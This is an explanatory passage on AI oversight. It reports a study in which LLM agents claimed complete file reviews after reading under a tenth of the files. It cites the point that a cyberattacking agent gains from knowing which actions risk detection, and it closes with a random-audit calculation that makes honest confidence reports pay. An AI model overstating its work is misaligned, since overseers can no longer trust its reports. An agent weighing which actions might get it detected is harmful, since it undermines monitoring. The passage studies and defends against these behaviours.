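Current agents make false claims about their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review large collections of files. Those that had read less than a tenth of the files claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them. One proposed explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. On easy tasks, doing the work and claiming to have done it usually go together, but on long tasks, making the claim takes much less effort than doing the work. The result shows that a report can be false even when the agent's own record of its actions contains the facts, though it doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

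Better self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack would benefit from knowing which actions were likely to fail, since a failed action could lead to the agent being detected.

Random checks of confident answers can reduce the incentive to overstate. In the example, suppose the overseer also checks a share $s$ of the answers above 90% and deducts $k$ points for each error found there. Honesty is then the better policy when

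$$0.09 + 0.4\,s\,k > 0.4$$

or when $sk$ is greater than 0.775. With a deduction of ten points, the overseer would need to check about 8% of the confident answers. The same checks would reveal how many confident errors there are and keep the correction table up to date. They work only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer.
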